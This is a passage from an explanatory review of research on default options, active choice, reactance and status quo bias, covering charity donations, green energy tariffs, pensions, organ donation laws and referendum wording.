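| None | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | €210 |
| €10 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 | €210 |
| €20 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 | €210 |
| €50 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | €210 |

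With a default of €20, three people who would have given €10 give €20 instead, adding €30, and one who would have given €50 gives €20, removing €30. With a default of €50, one donor goes up from €20 to €50, but three who would have given €10 decide that such a small gift is unwelcome and leave without giving. With a default of €10, one donor drops from €50 to €10, and four people who would otherwise have given nothing give €10 each.

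The €20 and €50 examples resemble what happened on Betterplace. When the donation field showed €20, some donors who would have given more and some who would have given less gave €20 instead. When it showed €50, most of those who switched to that amount would otherwise have given less. That should have raised more money, but only 3.23 percent of visitors gave, compared with 3.35 percent when the field showed zero, which meant about 200 fewer donations. The drop could be chance (P = 0.077).

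The effects on total donations may not have cancelled exactly, because a few large gifts make averages hard to measure precisely. The spread of donations that Altmann and colleagues report suggests a margin of error of about 16 cents for the difference between two of these averages. The €50 suggestion could therefore have cut revenue by about 5 percent or raised it by as much as 14 percent, a difference that would matter to a charity.

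The evidence that a low suggestion attracts new donors, as in the €10 example, comes from Goswami and Urminsky's *When should the ask be a nudge?*, which reports eight studies with 11,508 participants, including a large field experiment. A low default brought in more donors but reduced the average gift. Defaults raised revenue overall in the field experiment, though Goswami and Urminsky warn that their effects can sometimes cancel out. Any suggested amount also made people respond less to other information, such as favourable facts about the charity. About three-quarters of charities did not suggest an amount online when Biddle (2016) reported the research in *Study examines how organizations can boost charitable giving*.

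The Golub Capital Social Impact Lab at Stanford University ran a 14-month experiment with PayPal involving more than 400,000 donors. The researchers replaced the little-used $75 button in the row of suggested amounts on PayPal's charity page with one for either $10 or $200. The $10 button attracted more donors, and the $200 button raised more money. The buttons are not defaults, because none is preselected, but defaults involve a similar trade-off. In *Optimal Design of Default Donations*, Castro and Rodilitz have since developed an algorithm for choosing the suggested amounts that raise the most money. They show that common rules of thumb can perform poorly, partly because donors differ in their preferences and in how strongly they respond to suggestions.

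### Why tariffs and gifts respond differently

Green defaults last so long because an energy tariff is a contract that continues by itself. A Swiss household that did nothing in 2009 was still buying renewable power in year six without making another decision. A one-time gift ends when the payment goes through, and the next one takes a new visit and a new decision. A charity that pre-ticks a box for monthly giving is trying to get the same persistence, since the payments continue until the donor stops them.

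Duration does not explain why the German trial had such a large effect on the day people signed up. Those customers were filling in a form, as donors do, but people who visit an electricity supplier's website usually need electricity from someone. A visitor to a donation page can leave, as about 97 percent of Betterplace's visitors did. If the visitor does nothing, the charity gets nothing, and that is the default in the strict sense. The preset amount takes effect only when someone who has already decided to give confirms the payment. Altmann and colleagues distinguish such "default options" from "default rules", which apply even to people who remain passive, as the Swiss tariffs and opt-out donation laws do.

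The effect of a default also depends on which way it can move people. Nearly all Swiss customers had conventional power, so a green default could move them only towards green power. A suggested gift of €20 is in the middle of what people give, so it raises some donations and lowers others.

A default can raise the total given even when payments don't recur, as long as few people would otherwise have given more than the default. Altmann and colleagues' experiment on the donation website Betterplace is a good test of this. Donors could add a percentage to their gift as a one-off contribution to the website itself, and the researchers randomly set the default at 5, 10 or 15 percent. Few people would have chosen more than that, so the default could lower few people's contributions. The website received about 80 percent more in these contributions when the default was 15 percent than when it was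 5 percent, and donations to the charities did not fall.

Fewer donors kept the default extra contribution as it grew. Slightly more than half kept 5 percent, about 40 percent kept 10 percent and about 30 percent kept 15 percent. The green tariffs, by contrast, cost little more than conventional power. In Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*, Lotz warned that green power had been "extremely cheap" in the German trial and that the result might not hold where it costs more. The Swiss trial, with a premium of a centime or so, is also a poor guide to what would happen if renewable power cost a third more.

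### Later choices without a default

Field trials record real payments, often by people who don't know they are being studied, but they seldom measure whether those people think they ought to pay. Lotz suggested that refusing a green contract clashes with people's image of themselves as green, whereas not choosing one is easier to excuse. This is close to saying that the default changed what customers felt they owed. But customers who kept the green contract to save time, or because they took it for the supplier's recommendation, would look the same in the sales data.

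If a default changes someone's sense of duty, the change should carry over into later choices that have no default. The evidence on this is limited and mixed. Liebe and colleagues looked for moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel free to do something worse. They found no disproportionate rise in electricity use among households that accepted the green tariff. This is evidence against moral licensing, but it doesn't show that households felt a new duty to the climate, which might have led them to use less electricity.

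The new buttons on PayPal made people more likely to give again for up to 18 months, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Susan Athey, an economist who worked on the study, thinks this was because donors had learned that giving is easy. *Impact Matters for Giving at Checkout*, by Athey, Cerosimo and colleagues, also found that small requests for donations at PayPal's checkout neither encouraged nor displaced later giving. Both experiments concern requests and suggested amounts, so they are only indirect evidence about defaults.

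Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015), in *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, found a spillover from defaults in a laboratory game. Players decided how much to contribute to a shared fund, and the default numbers on the screen matched either a player who contributes nothing or one who contributes as much as the others do. Most players changed the numbers, but the defaults still affected their strategies, including in a later game without defaults. It is unclear whether the players had changed their view of what was fair or only their guess about what the others would do. A default that favors giving can also make people less willing to give in another way. For example, people who imagined an opt-out system for organ donation became less willing to give a kidney while alive.

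The Swiss survey is a rough test of whether a default's effect lasts after the default is removed. If four years on a green tariff had convinced people that decent households buy green power, most of them should have chosen that tariff again when nothing was preselected, but fewer than a third did. About another quarter chose a greener one, though they may already have favored green power. Ghesla and colleagues did not know what the same households would have chosen in 2013, so they could not tell whether the tariff had changed anyone's mind.

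## Asking people to choose: active choice and enhanced active choice

In 2013 the Swiss electricity supplier could have asked every customer to pick one of its five contracts, with none preselected. This design, called active choice, has no default and requires people to state a choice. Since no option takes effect through silence, none can be described as "doing nothing", and everyone who ends up with an option has acted. When Baron and Ritov removed the default from their cholesterol questions, people no longer reliably preferred staying on a drug to switching. Active choice might therefore weaken omission bias as well as default effects.

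Active choice can take several forms:

- Mandated choice. The person can't finish some other task without answering. To get a driving licence, for example, an applicant must tick either "I want to register as an organ donor" or "I do not want to register as an organ donor".
- Prompted choice. Somebody puts the question, but the person may leave it unanswered. New York's licence form has offered "yes" and "skip this question" since 2013.
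- Enhanced active choice. The wording stresses the advantage of one option or the cost of the other. An employee might choose between "I want to join the pension plan and receive my employer's contribution" and "I don't want to join, and I don't want my employer's contribution".

Active choice can work better when people must answer. Gosnell (2017) cites a junk mail experiment by Liebig and Rommel in which mandated choice did more to overcome status quo bias than a looser form of active choice.

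### The pension form

The physician Aaron Spital argued for mandated choice in organ donation in the 1990s, relying on opinion surveys. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied real choices at a large American financial company that had adopted the design by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the company's 401(k) plan, a pension scheme in which employees invest part of their pay. The form came in a packet with legally required tax and employment papers, and only 5 percent of employees failed to return it. The company then switched to telephone enrolment, and new employees stayed out of the plan unless they called.

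Carroll and colleagues compared about 2,200 people hired in the first seven months of 1997, who received the form, with about 2,300 hired in the same months of 1998, who had to phone to join the plan. After three months, 69 percent of the form group were in the plan, compared with 41 percent of the phone group, which took 30 months to reach 69 percent. The gap was 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, so the form mostly led people to make a decision earlier that many would have made later.

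The groups also differed in other ways. Employees with the form believed they would have to wait until January if they missed the deadline, which may have hurried some of them. But if that were the whole explanation, the difference between the groups should have disappeared within a year. Carroll and colleagues could not separate the effect of requiring an answer from the effect of replacing paper with a telephone line.

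Reminding people does not seem to be enough. Carroll and colleagues also analysed a survey about retirement saving sent to 1,503 employees who had not joined their company's plan. Of the 123 who filled it in, four (3.3 percent) joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who did not reply.

A prompt that requires an answer can work better. Penn Medicine's *A Little Nudge May Provide a Big Boost to Flu Vaccination Rates* describes clinics where the electronic record alerted staff that a patient was due for a flu vaccine and asked them to accept or decline the order. Vaccination rose by 6 percent more than in clinics without the alert, a relative increase of 37 percent from the year before. However, the alert combined a reminder with a choice, and the clinician made that choice.

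### Enhanced wording

The pension form worded its two options even-handedly. Punam Keller, a marketing professor, thought this gave employees too little guidance. "As a marketer, I thought I could do better," she says in Tuck School of Business' *The Science of Better Choices*. In *Enhanced active choice*, Keller, Harlam and colleagues (2011) tested her alternative by asking each of a group of university staff one of two hypothetical questions.

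| Design | Would get a flu shot (%), 55 people | Want a reminder to get one (%), 110 people |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 42 | 45 |
| Opt-out | not tested | 52 |
| Active choice | 62 | 52 |
| Enhanced active choice | 75 | 93 |

In the flu shot question, the enhanced options linked getting the shot to a lower risk of flu and a $50 saving, and linked refusing it to giving up both. With about 18 people per version, the gap between 62 and 75 percent could easily be chance. In the reminder question, plain active choice did no better than opt-out and little better than opt-in. Keller and colleagues report that active choice beat opt-in by 72 percent to 45 percent, but the 72 percent combines the plain and enhanced versions, and nearly all the advantage came from the enhanced one.

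The enhanced reminder question did more than stress a drawback. Employees who declined a reminder had to choose "I want to remind myself to get a flu shot", so those who did not intend to get one could not answer honestly. In the wording Keller and colleagues give, the order of the options also differed, with the refusal first in the plain version and the reminder first in the enhanced one.

Keller and colleagues think that active choice works partly by making people anticipate regret. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' expected regret at missing a flu shot averaged 3.0 under opt-out, 3.5 under opt-in, 4.0 under active choice and 5.0 under enhanced active choice. But participants gave these ratings after choosing, so their choices may have affected how much regret they expected.

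Keller and colleagues also ran two field trials offering automatic refills to customers of CVS/Caremark, a company that manages prescription benefits. In a trial with 9,950 customers, a recorded telephone message with enhanced wording enrolled 32 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for the usual message. They call the usual message opt-in, but both messages asked people to press 1 or 2, so the trial mainly compared two wordings.

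The other trial, on the company's website, involved 11,182 customers. Enrolment was 21.9 percent among those who could not leave the page without choosing, and 12.3 percent among those who could ignore the offer. Customers who had to choose were more likely to drop out later, 15.2 percent against 10.2 percent. If these are shares of the people who enrolled, about 18.6 percent of those who had to choose still stayed in the programme, compared with 11 percent of the others. But the group given the enhanced choice also faced the question on every visit, and neither trial included a plain active choice, so it is unclear how much the wording itself contributed.

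Other organisations have since adopted the technique. *Enabling Healthy Choices* (ideas42, 2022) describes its use in emails to New York City employees, only 21 percent of whom had got a flu shot in the 2015–16 season.

### A yes or no on organ donation

In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, which used hypothetical choices, consent to organ donation was 37 percentage points higher when people had to answer than under opt-in. California and New York then changed their licence forms. Kessler and Roth obtained the forms of 50 American jurisdictions and found that 41 used a yes/no question (*Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, 2025).

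Kessler and Roth tested the change with real registrations by linking their software to the Massachusetts donor registry, which let 1,043 residents change their status during the study. Of these, 377 were not yet donors. Some saw a single box to tick if they wanted to join, and others had to choose between joining and not joining. Those who had to choose were 2 to 4 percentage points less likely to register, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of less than about 14 points in this group, but it rules out anything close to the 37 points in the hypothetical study.

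Kessler and Roth also compared states that changed their forms with states that did not. After California introduced its yes/no question in 2011, its registration rate was 2 to 5 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted. New York's change in 2013 had no clear effect. Hawaii went from yes/no to opt-in in 2014, and its rate also seemed to fall, by 2 or 3 points. Pooling the three states gives an effect of about zero. An earlier version of the research, *Don't Take 'No' For An Answer*, emphasized the fall in California.

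Asking again did increase registration. The unregistered participants had all passed up a chance to join when they got their licence or identity card, but about 27 percent joined this time, whichever form of the question they saw. Only 6 of the 666 registered donors left. Some of those who joined may have felt that the researchers wanted them to say yes. Showing people a list of the organs they could donate raised registration by a further 12 percentage points, although that estimate is imprecise.

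A recorded "no" may also affect what a family does later. Kessler and Roth asked 803 people online whether relatives should donate the organs of someone who had not registered. Of those asked, 38 percent said yes when the person had left an opt-in box blank, compared with 27 percent when the person had selected "no".

Suppose that, of 100 people who could become donors when they die, 27 register under each design. If the families of the other 73 behaved as the survey suggests, they would agree to donation in about 28 cases under opt-in and about 19 under yes/no. Mandated choice would then lead to fewer donors, even though the same number of people registered.

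Whether this counts against mandated choice depends on what people meant by "no". A reviewer of Kessler and Roth's article pointed out that mandated choice lets people who object make their wishes clear, and a family that respects those wishes does what the dead person asked. But more than a quarter of the unregistered participants joined when asked again, so people who tick "no" at a licence counter may be less decided than their families think.

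### Guilt and green energy

Active choice may also change what people feel they ought to do. Hedlin and Sunstein (2016), in *Does Active Choosing Promote Green Energy Use*, asked 1,245 Americans to imagine one of three situations. The default was green energy in the first and standard energy in the second. In the third, the government had cancelled their energy plan, and they had to choose a green or a standard provider. For half of the participants, green energy cost an extra $25 a month.

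Hedlin gives the results in Angle's *Is guilt a good motivator for pro-social behaviour?* (2015). When the prices were equal, active choice and the green default produced the same enrolment. When green energy cost more, 56 percent enrolled under active choice, 39 percent under the green default and 26 percent under the standard default. Participants also rated how guilty they would feel about not enrolling. Expected guilt was highest under active choice, and participants who expected to feel guiltier were more likely to enrol. Hedlin and Sunstein suggest that people who resented being put on a more expensive tariff felt less guilty about leaving it.

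This is some of the more direct evidence that the design of a choice affects people's sense of duty. It also fits Lotz's suggestion that not choosing a green contract is easier to excuse than refusing one. But feeling guilty is not quite the same as judging that one has a duty, and asking people about guilt may have prompted some of it.

The experiment is a poor guide to whether active choice would enrol more households than a green default. Everyone in it read the question and answered, whereas many real customers stay on a tariff because they never look at the letter. Defaults kept more than four in five Swiss households on green power, though the premium there was far below $25 a month. The active choice scenario also removed both the default and the participants' current plan, so they had no existing tariff to keep.

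### Whether active choice is neutral

Carroll and colleagues call active choice a weaker form of paternalism than a default because it "does not presuppose an answer to the problem". That description fits an evenly worded question, but a question can also be worded to favour one side.

The effect of active choice on enrolment depends on which default it replaces. Compared with opt-in, requiring an answer raises enrolment when people want to join but keep putting it off. Compared with opt-out, it can lower enrolment, because some people would have stayed in without thinking about it. The designer must also put one option first and decide how to describe a refusal. Enhanced active choice openly uses these decisions to favour one answer, so it is a frame that steers people, as defaults do.

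Most designs also need a rule for people who never answer. The pension company treated an unreturned form as a decision not to join, although it did not advertise this. Similarly, an alarm at midnight could prompt the nurse to choose between 10 and 20 milligrams, but the pump must deliver some dose until she responds. If it stays at 10, then 10 is the default.

### Whether requiring a choice is paternalistic

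The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who favour active choice out of respect for freedom often overlook that some people prefer not to choose. For example, a patient who trusts her doctor may reasonably prefer not to compare drugs herself. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), Sunstein says that an institution which overrides this preference may well be acting paternalistically. His *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* adds that a forced choice can act as a "hedonic or cognitive tax" on people with limited attention. *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (Sunstein, 2017) recommends "simplified active choosing", which asks people to choose but lets them take a default instead.

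Carroll and colleagues accept the label but think the paternalism is mild, since employees must think about saving but may still decide against it. Another reply is that institutions sometimes require answers for the benefit of people other than the chooser. A person's answer about organ donation matters to patients awaiting transplants and spares relatives a guess, and making someone spend a minute for other people's benefit is not paternalism. This reply is weaker for pensions, where the employee is the main beneficiary. Simplified active choosing meets much of Sunstein's objection, but it brings back a default and the question of who sets it.

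### When to ask and when to set a default

Carroll and colleagues use a model of procrastination to compare the two approaches. Suppose a worker's savings rate is wrong, which costs her $5 a month, and changing it takes effort worth $20. Over a year the wrong rate costs $60, so she should change it now. But suppose she gives anything in the future only half the weight of the present (β = 0.5 in the model). Changing the rate today costs $20, while waiting a month costs $25, including the $5 for the delay, which feels like $12.50 at half weight. She therefore puts it off, expecting to act next month, when the same reasoning will apply. The workers in Carroll and colleagues' main model foresee their delays, but they can still wait too long.

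In the model, requiring an answer is best when people procrastinate badly, especially if they need different savings rates. When their needs are similar and they procrastinate less, a default close to the typical need is better. If needs vary widely but people procrastinate little, the best default may be one that suits few people, such as saving nothing, because it pushes the people it suits worst to switch quickly.

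The model assumes that employees know their own needs better than the employer does. Carroll and colleagues think this is plausible for how much to save but not for how to invest the savings, since many people understand little about shares and bonds. An employer could therefore require employees to state a savings rate, but invest their savings in a default fund unless they choose another.

For green energy, Sunstein and Reisch (2014) usually prefer active choice when whoever would set the default lacks information, when interest groups might influence the default, and when the choice has little effect on other people. The case for a green default is stronger if pollution does serious harm. Active choice is also an alternative where a default is illegal. American law, for instance, requires people to make a positive statement before they can join a donor registry.

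In moral choices, another advantage of active choice is that neither option gets the leniency people show to omissions. It therefore works well when people reasonably disagree about what they owe and have time to think, but poorly when a delay could hurt somebody. A ward could still ask the nurse to choose the midnight dose, but it would need a safe default dose for the nights when she is busy with another patient.

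## Surveys and experiments on resentment of defaults and partisan judgment

In Hedlin and Sunstein's experiment, fewer people signed up for a costlier green tariff when it was the default than when they had to choose for themselves, perhaps because the default annoyed them. Psychologists call this kind of resistance reactance. People who feel that an option puts pressure on their freedom may reject it even if they would otherwise have accepted it.

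The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. In *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy*, De Jonge, Zeelenberg and Verlegh (2018) explain that people under pressure sometimes do the opposite of what the other side wants to regain a sense of control, even if that leaves them worse off. A default leaves every option open, but it can still provoke reactance if people suspect someone is trying to steer them.

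Researchers can look for reactance in what people choose, but a customer who leaves a green tariff may only want to save money. Hedlin and Sunstein inferred reactance without measuring it. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, used two questionnaires, which are a more direct method. One asked participants whether a particular default had threatened their freedom, manipulated or pressured them, or made them irritated or angry. The other used 14 general statements to measure how prone each person is to reactance.

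### Judging a default by its politics

Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, tested whether people's politics affect which nudges they find acceptable. They described five nudges, including automatic enrolment, to 462 American adults and paired each with a randomly chosen example. Some examples served liberal causes, such as food aid for the poor or safe-sex education, and others served conservative ones, such as tax breaks for high earners or school courses on intelligent design. The instructions told participants to put the example aside and judge the nudge as a general approach to policy. Participants rated how far they supported each nudge and how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was.

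Participants still rated a nudge more favourably when the example suited their politics. Another 355 adults read about a law encouraging companies to enrol staff automatically in pension plans. Some read that the Bush administration had enforced it and others that the Obama administration had (in fact both did). The researchers then asked 107 senior officials and 48 mayors about automatic enrolment, again with a liberal or a conservative example. The table gives a nudge's estimated advantage, in standard deviations, when the example or president was on the participant's own side.

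| Participants | What the researchers varied | "Very liberal" participants | "Very conservative" participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 adults | Cause in the example | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 adults | President enforcing the law | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 officials | Food aid or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 mayors | Safe-sex education or intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 |

These are predictions for people at the two ends of the political scale, from a line fitted to everyone's answers. Moderates showed much less bias. The result for mayors could be chance (P = 0.079), and the one for presidents is borderline. Tannenbaum and colleagues left out 73 people who already knew the pension law, and including them raises the P value from 0.05 to 0.12. The results for the 462 adults and the officials are firmer.

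The two studies of the general public also included descriptions of nudges that named no cause or president. Participants' politics did not reliably correlate with their ratings of these nudges (0.00 and −0.06). People with libertarian views liked nudges less even without an example, so some opposition is a matter of principle. But when there was an example, attitudes to its cause predicted the ratings about three times as strongly as libertarian views did.

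Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that when people are asked to judge a method, they answer an easier question, whether they like its goal or sponsor. This can be reasonable, since someone who learns that officials use defaults for ends she opposes has some reason to want them to have fewer such tools. But a pension default works the same way under either president, so the president's name is a poor reason to call it manipulative.

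The ratings measure opinions, and people may keep a default they object to. Customers with little sympathy for the Green party may have done so in the German tariff trial.

### What approval surveys can tell us

Reisch and Sunstein's surveys in six European countries found broad support for nudges. De Jonge and colleagues report that nudges often had more support than taxes or bans, though support differed considerably between countries. Support had no clear link with political orientation, except in the United States.

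That need not conflict with the partisan results, because the surveys measured something else. A question about a particular nudge covers both its method and its goal, and Reisch and Sunstein concluded that people had stronger opinions about goals than about methods. In many countries, respondents supported subliminal advertising against smoking and overeating, a method Reisch and Sunstein consider highly inappropriate. High approval of a nudge may therefore reflect only support for its goal, such as reducing smoking.

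The same confusion can affect debates about organ donation. In *What Determines Support for Donor Registration Systems?*, Dijker, de Bakker and colleagues (2019) suggest that people misunderstand each other because they mix their attitude to donation with their view of what the state may do. Majority approval also gives little information about the minority who object. De Jonge and colleagues cite work by Arad and Rubinstein in which a significant proportion of people objected to nudges towards saving and healthy eating although they supported those goals, apparently because they disliked manipulation.

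### Telling people about the default

If defaults work only because people don't notice them, warning people about them should remove their effect. A warning might even backfire by provoking reactance. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with hypothetical advance directives, documents that state which treatments a person would want when dying and too ill to say. They report the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027. Most participants were well educated, and their average age was about 50. For each of five treatments, such as a feeding tube, the form came with one option already ticked, either the one that would prolong life or the one that would spare discomfort.

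Among people who had no warning about the defaults, 46.9 percent chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2 percent chose it when prolonging life was the default, a gap of about 17 points. Among those who learned about the defaults beforehand, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 percent, a gap of about 10 points. When the people with no warning later learned about the defaults and filled in a blank form, a gap of 11 points remained. Defaults had no effect on the broader question of whether care should aim at comfort or a longer life, perhaps because these participants already had firm views about it.

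The warning also told people that other participants had a different default. That made it hard to see the default as a recommendation, which may be why the gap narrowed. A hospital that explained why it chose a default would give patients a reason to follow it as well as a warning.

In an experiment with real money, Bruns and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would give to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission permits. Most groups saw a button for giving €8 and another for choosing a different amount, and the researchers varied what they told participants.

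| What students saw | Students | Average gift | Gave exactly €8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 45 | €1.67 | 0 |
| €8 default | 46 | €3.24 | 20 |
| Default, with a warning that it might influence them | 43 | €2.49 | 7 |
| Default, with its purpose of encouraging higher gifts | 39 | €2.92 | 15 |
| Default, with both messages | 41 | €2.85 | 17 |

Gifts did not differ reliably among the four groups with a default, and neither message made students feel more threatened or angry. Students prone to reactance did not respond differently to the messages either. But the groups were small. Gifts were €0.75 lower with the default plus the warning than with the default alone, with a margin of error of about €1.30, so the warning could have had no effect or could have cancelled the default's whole effect of €1.57.

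Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) found in seven experiments that disclosure changed how fair people thought a default was but did not weaken its effect. A default leads people to dwell on reasons for choosing it, and they don't know how to correct for this even when they are aware of it. The researchers add in The Conversation's *Default choices have big impact* that disclosure improved people's opinion of whoever set the default, even when that person's motives were selfish. This may reassure companies, but it means disclosure does little to protect consumers.

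*Transparency effects on policy compliance* concludes that explaining how a default works can even make it more effective, and suggests that people may find someone who volunteers this information more persuasive. A warning may weaken a default somewhat, but none of these experiments found that it reversed the effect. Lemken's *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, a review of 61 studies, treats disclosure as one of several design features that affect both the ethics and the success of a default.

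Bruns and Perino (2023), in *The role of autonomy and reactance for nudging*, compared a default with a recommendation and a mandate. People felt that the default threatened their freedom more than a recommendation to do the same thing, but less than a mandate. A default can therefore cause some resentment even though it is easy to refuse. However, people who feel their freedom is threatened do not always resist.

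### Dutch refusals after the 2016 vote

The strongest field evidence of a backlash comes from the Netherlands. On 13 September 2016, the lower house of parliament passed a bill, by 75 votes to 74, to make every adult an organ donor unless they objected (Eerste Kamer, 2016). People began registering refusals at once, although the upper house had not yet voted and the law would not apply until 2020. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017) report in *Choice architecture 2.0* that refusals rose to roughly 40 times the number in earlier months before slowly returning to their previous rate.

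A registration drive that October drew a record 50,000 people, and 76 percent of them said no, according to DutchNews (2016), an English-language news site. Gènéthique's *The Netherlands* (2016) gives the breakdown:

| | Said no | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| People registering for the first time | 26,430 | 5,414 |
| People changing an earlier entry | 11,025 | 6,511 |

The first row is weak evidence of reactance. Under opt-in, people who did not want to donate could stay off the register, though relatives might then be asked. The bill meant that they would soon have to record a refusal, so many of the new entries may be old preferences that people had never needed to state. The second row is harder to explain this way, because people who had already agreed to donate would be donors under either law and had no practical reason to withdraw. Krijnen and colleagues confirm that some of the people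 who refused had previously consented. Some of them may have changed their minds only because the news made them think about donation, as the 6,511 who changed to yes perhaps did.

Consents still outnumbered refusals after the backlash. From early 2016 to mid-2017, refusals rose by 152,000 to 1.71 million, while consents rose by 36,000 to 3.6 million, according to NL Times' *More Dutch say 'no' to donating organs*. A second wave of refusals followed when the upper house passed the bill in February 2018. DutchNews' *New organ donor law prompts flurry of ‘no donation’ registrations* (2018) reported 24,500 refusals among nearly 29,500 new entries, and more than 6,000 registered people who switched to no.

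Young people seem to have reacted most. The share of 18- and 19-year-olds who had registered an objection rose from 4 percent in 2017 to 11 percent in 2018, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Donor register includes 6.3 million persons*. Its more recent *8.1 million adults are registered for organ donation* reports that among people aged 18 to 24 who recorded a choice, over 45 percent refused, up from 41 percent in 2022. That figure overstates opposition, because under opt-out, young people who are willing to donate don't have to record a choice. The change of law had no clear effect on the number of deceased donors.

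### Reading a default as a message

Krijnen and colleagues explain the Dutch reaction by treating a default as part of an exchange between the person who sets it and the people who face it. People first ask what the setter believes and wants, and then may ask what their own choice will convey to others. A Dutch donor could infer that parliament wanted more organs, see the default as an attempt at coercion, and withdraw in protest. Many people did announce their refusals on social media.

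People may infer a message that the designer did not intend. In a programme designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees who had declined to start saving for retirement could commit to saving more after a future pay rise, and their savings rose. But when John Beshears and his colleagues offered employees a choice between saving now and saving later, total contributions fell. The employees may have concluded that their employer did not think saving was urgent, and a follow-up laboratory experiment supported this explanation.

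What a choice conveys about a person matters most when the choice is embarrassing. Krijnen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could take a test for a fictional disease. The default had more effect when the disease spread through unprotected sex than when it spread through coughs. Asking for the test might suggest that a person had taken risks, and refusing a routine test might suggest that they had something to hide.

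Krijnen and colleagues expect people to think about the designer's motives when they are unsure what they want, distrust the designer, care about the decision, notice a change or learn that somebody arranged the options on purpose. They admit that their account of the Dutch case is speculative, but it does explain why a design without a default can also provoke resistance. In the early 1990s, refusals to donate organs rose markedly in Virginia and Texas after the states began requiring driving licence applicants to answer yes or no. As in the Netherlands, though, some of those people may have been stating an objection they had never had to record before.

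### When a default backfires

Distrust is the cause with the most direct support. Krijnen and colleagues cite several laboratory and field studies in which defaults set by distrusted people or companies failed or backfired. This fits the idea that people treat a default as advice, since advice from someone you distrust can be a reason to do the opposite. For example, a shopper who thinks a seller is pushing an expensive upgrade may remove it from the order. None of the disclosure experiments described above tested a default set by an AI system, so we don't know whether people would resent one more or less than a default set by a person.

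Whether a default promotes a contested value also seems to matter, but the evidence is less direct. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people condemn a default when they dislike its goal, but did not show that people act against it. De Jonge and colleagues cite a study of hypothetical choices about the HPV vaccine, which many parents find controversial. Parents were more likely to agree to vaccination under opt-in than under opt-out or a neutral question, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. In Hedlin and Sunstein's experiment, by contrast, the obstacle seems to have been cost.

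A visible motive is probably not enough by itself to make people resent a default. Students in Rotterdam who were told that the default was meant to raise their gifts gave about as much as those who were not told, and in experiments by Steffel and colleagues even selfish motives did no harm once disclosed. Participants in both cases had little at stake. The Dutch bill had a well-publicised aim, concerned people's own bodies and divided parliament almost evenly, and not everyone trusted the government. In such a dispute, a visible motive gives people who already object something to protest against.

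Krijnen and colleagues suggest that Dutch politicians could have presented the bill as a way to carry out the wishes of the many people who wanted to donate but had never registered. This might have caused less resentment, but it would have been honest only if that was the real reason for the bill.

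## Ballot questions that name one side as the status quo

In the Netherlands, parliament chose the new default and citizens reacted to it. In a referendum, citizens vote on the rule itself. Whoever writes the question decides whether and how to describe the current law, and whether "yes" means keeping it or ending it.

A ballot question that names one side as the status quo gives voters a baseline. Suppose voters read that same-sex couples can currently marry and must decide whether to end this. Voting to end it takes away a right the couples have. If voters read instead that such couples cannot marry, voting against a change seems only to leave them where they were. The couples end up unable to marry in both cases, but only the first vote looks like harming them.

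### Three effects on the same vote

Wording can affect a vote in at least three ways, which people often merge:

- Preference for the status quo. Voters lean towards whatever they take to be the existing law.
- Agreement with "yes". Voters lean towards one answer word whatever it commits them to, a yes–no bias that AI models can show too.
- Confusion. Voters know what they want but choose the wrong answer.

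In the 2014 Scottish referendum, "yes" meant independence, so a preference for the status quo would have helped the "no" side and a liking for "yes" would have helped the independence side. In the question first proposed for the 2016 referendum on the European Union (EU), "yes" meant staying in, so both tendencies would have helped the side that wanted to stay. When voters are confused by the question, the more popular side loses more votes because it has more supporters who can vote the wrong way by mistake. If 60 percent of voters favour a measure and a tenth of each side votes the wrong way, the measure gets 58 percent.

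### Experiments on ballot wording

In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues (2017) asked Americans online to vote on five policies affecting the rights of minorities, and collected 5,720 answers. Each question had a neutral version, a version stating that the law currently denied the right, and one stating that the law currently granted it. For same-sex marriage, the neutral version asked whether the state constitution should recognise such marriages. The other two asked whether to amend the law "to grant same-sex couples the right to marry" or "to eliminate the right of same-sex couples to marry". The table shows the share who voted for the right, from the study's online appendix.

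| Issue | Current law not mentioned (%) | Law now denies the right (%) | Law now grants the right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 81 | 83 | 82 |
| Medical marijuana | 95 | 88 | 86 |
| Gambling on tribal land | 77 | 71 | 84 |
| Voting by people under guardianship for mental illness | 59 | 39 | 58 |
| Registering to vote on election day | 77 | 38 (as printed) | 67 |
| All issues | 78 | 70 | 76 |

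The figures for laws that deny the right average 64 percent, not 70, so one of them is probably a misprint. A figure of 68 for election-day registration would fit.

Support was 8 points lower when people read that the right did not exist. A preference for the status quo predicts this drop, but it also predicts higher support when people read that the right did exist. Support in that case was instead about 2 points lower than under the neutral wording, a difference that could be chance. The wording had no effect on the marriage question, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. Barber and colleagues put the overall effect of status quo bias at 5 to 8 points and found it largest among the least informed.

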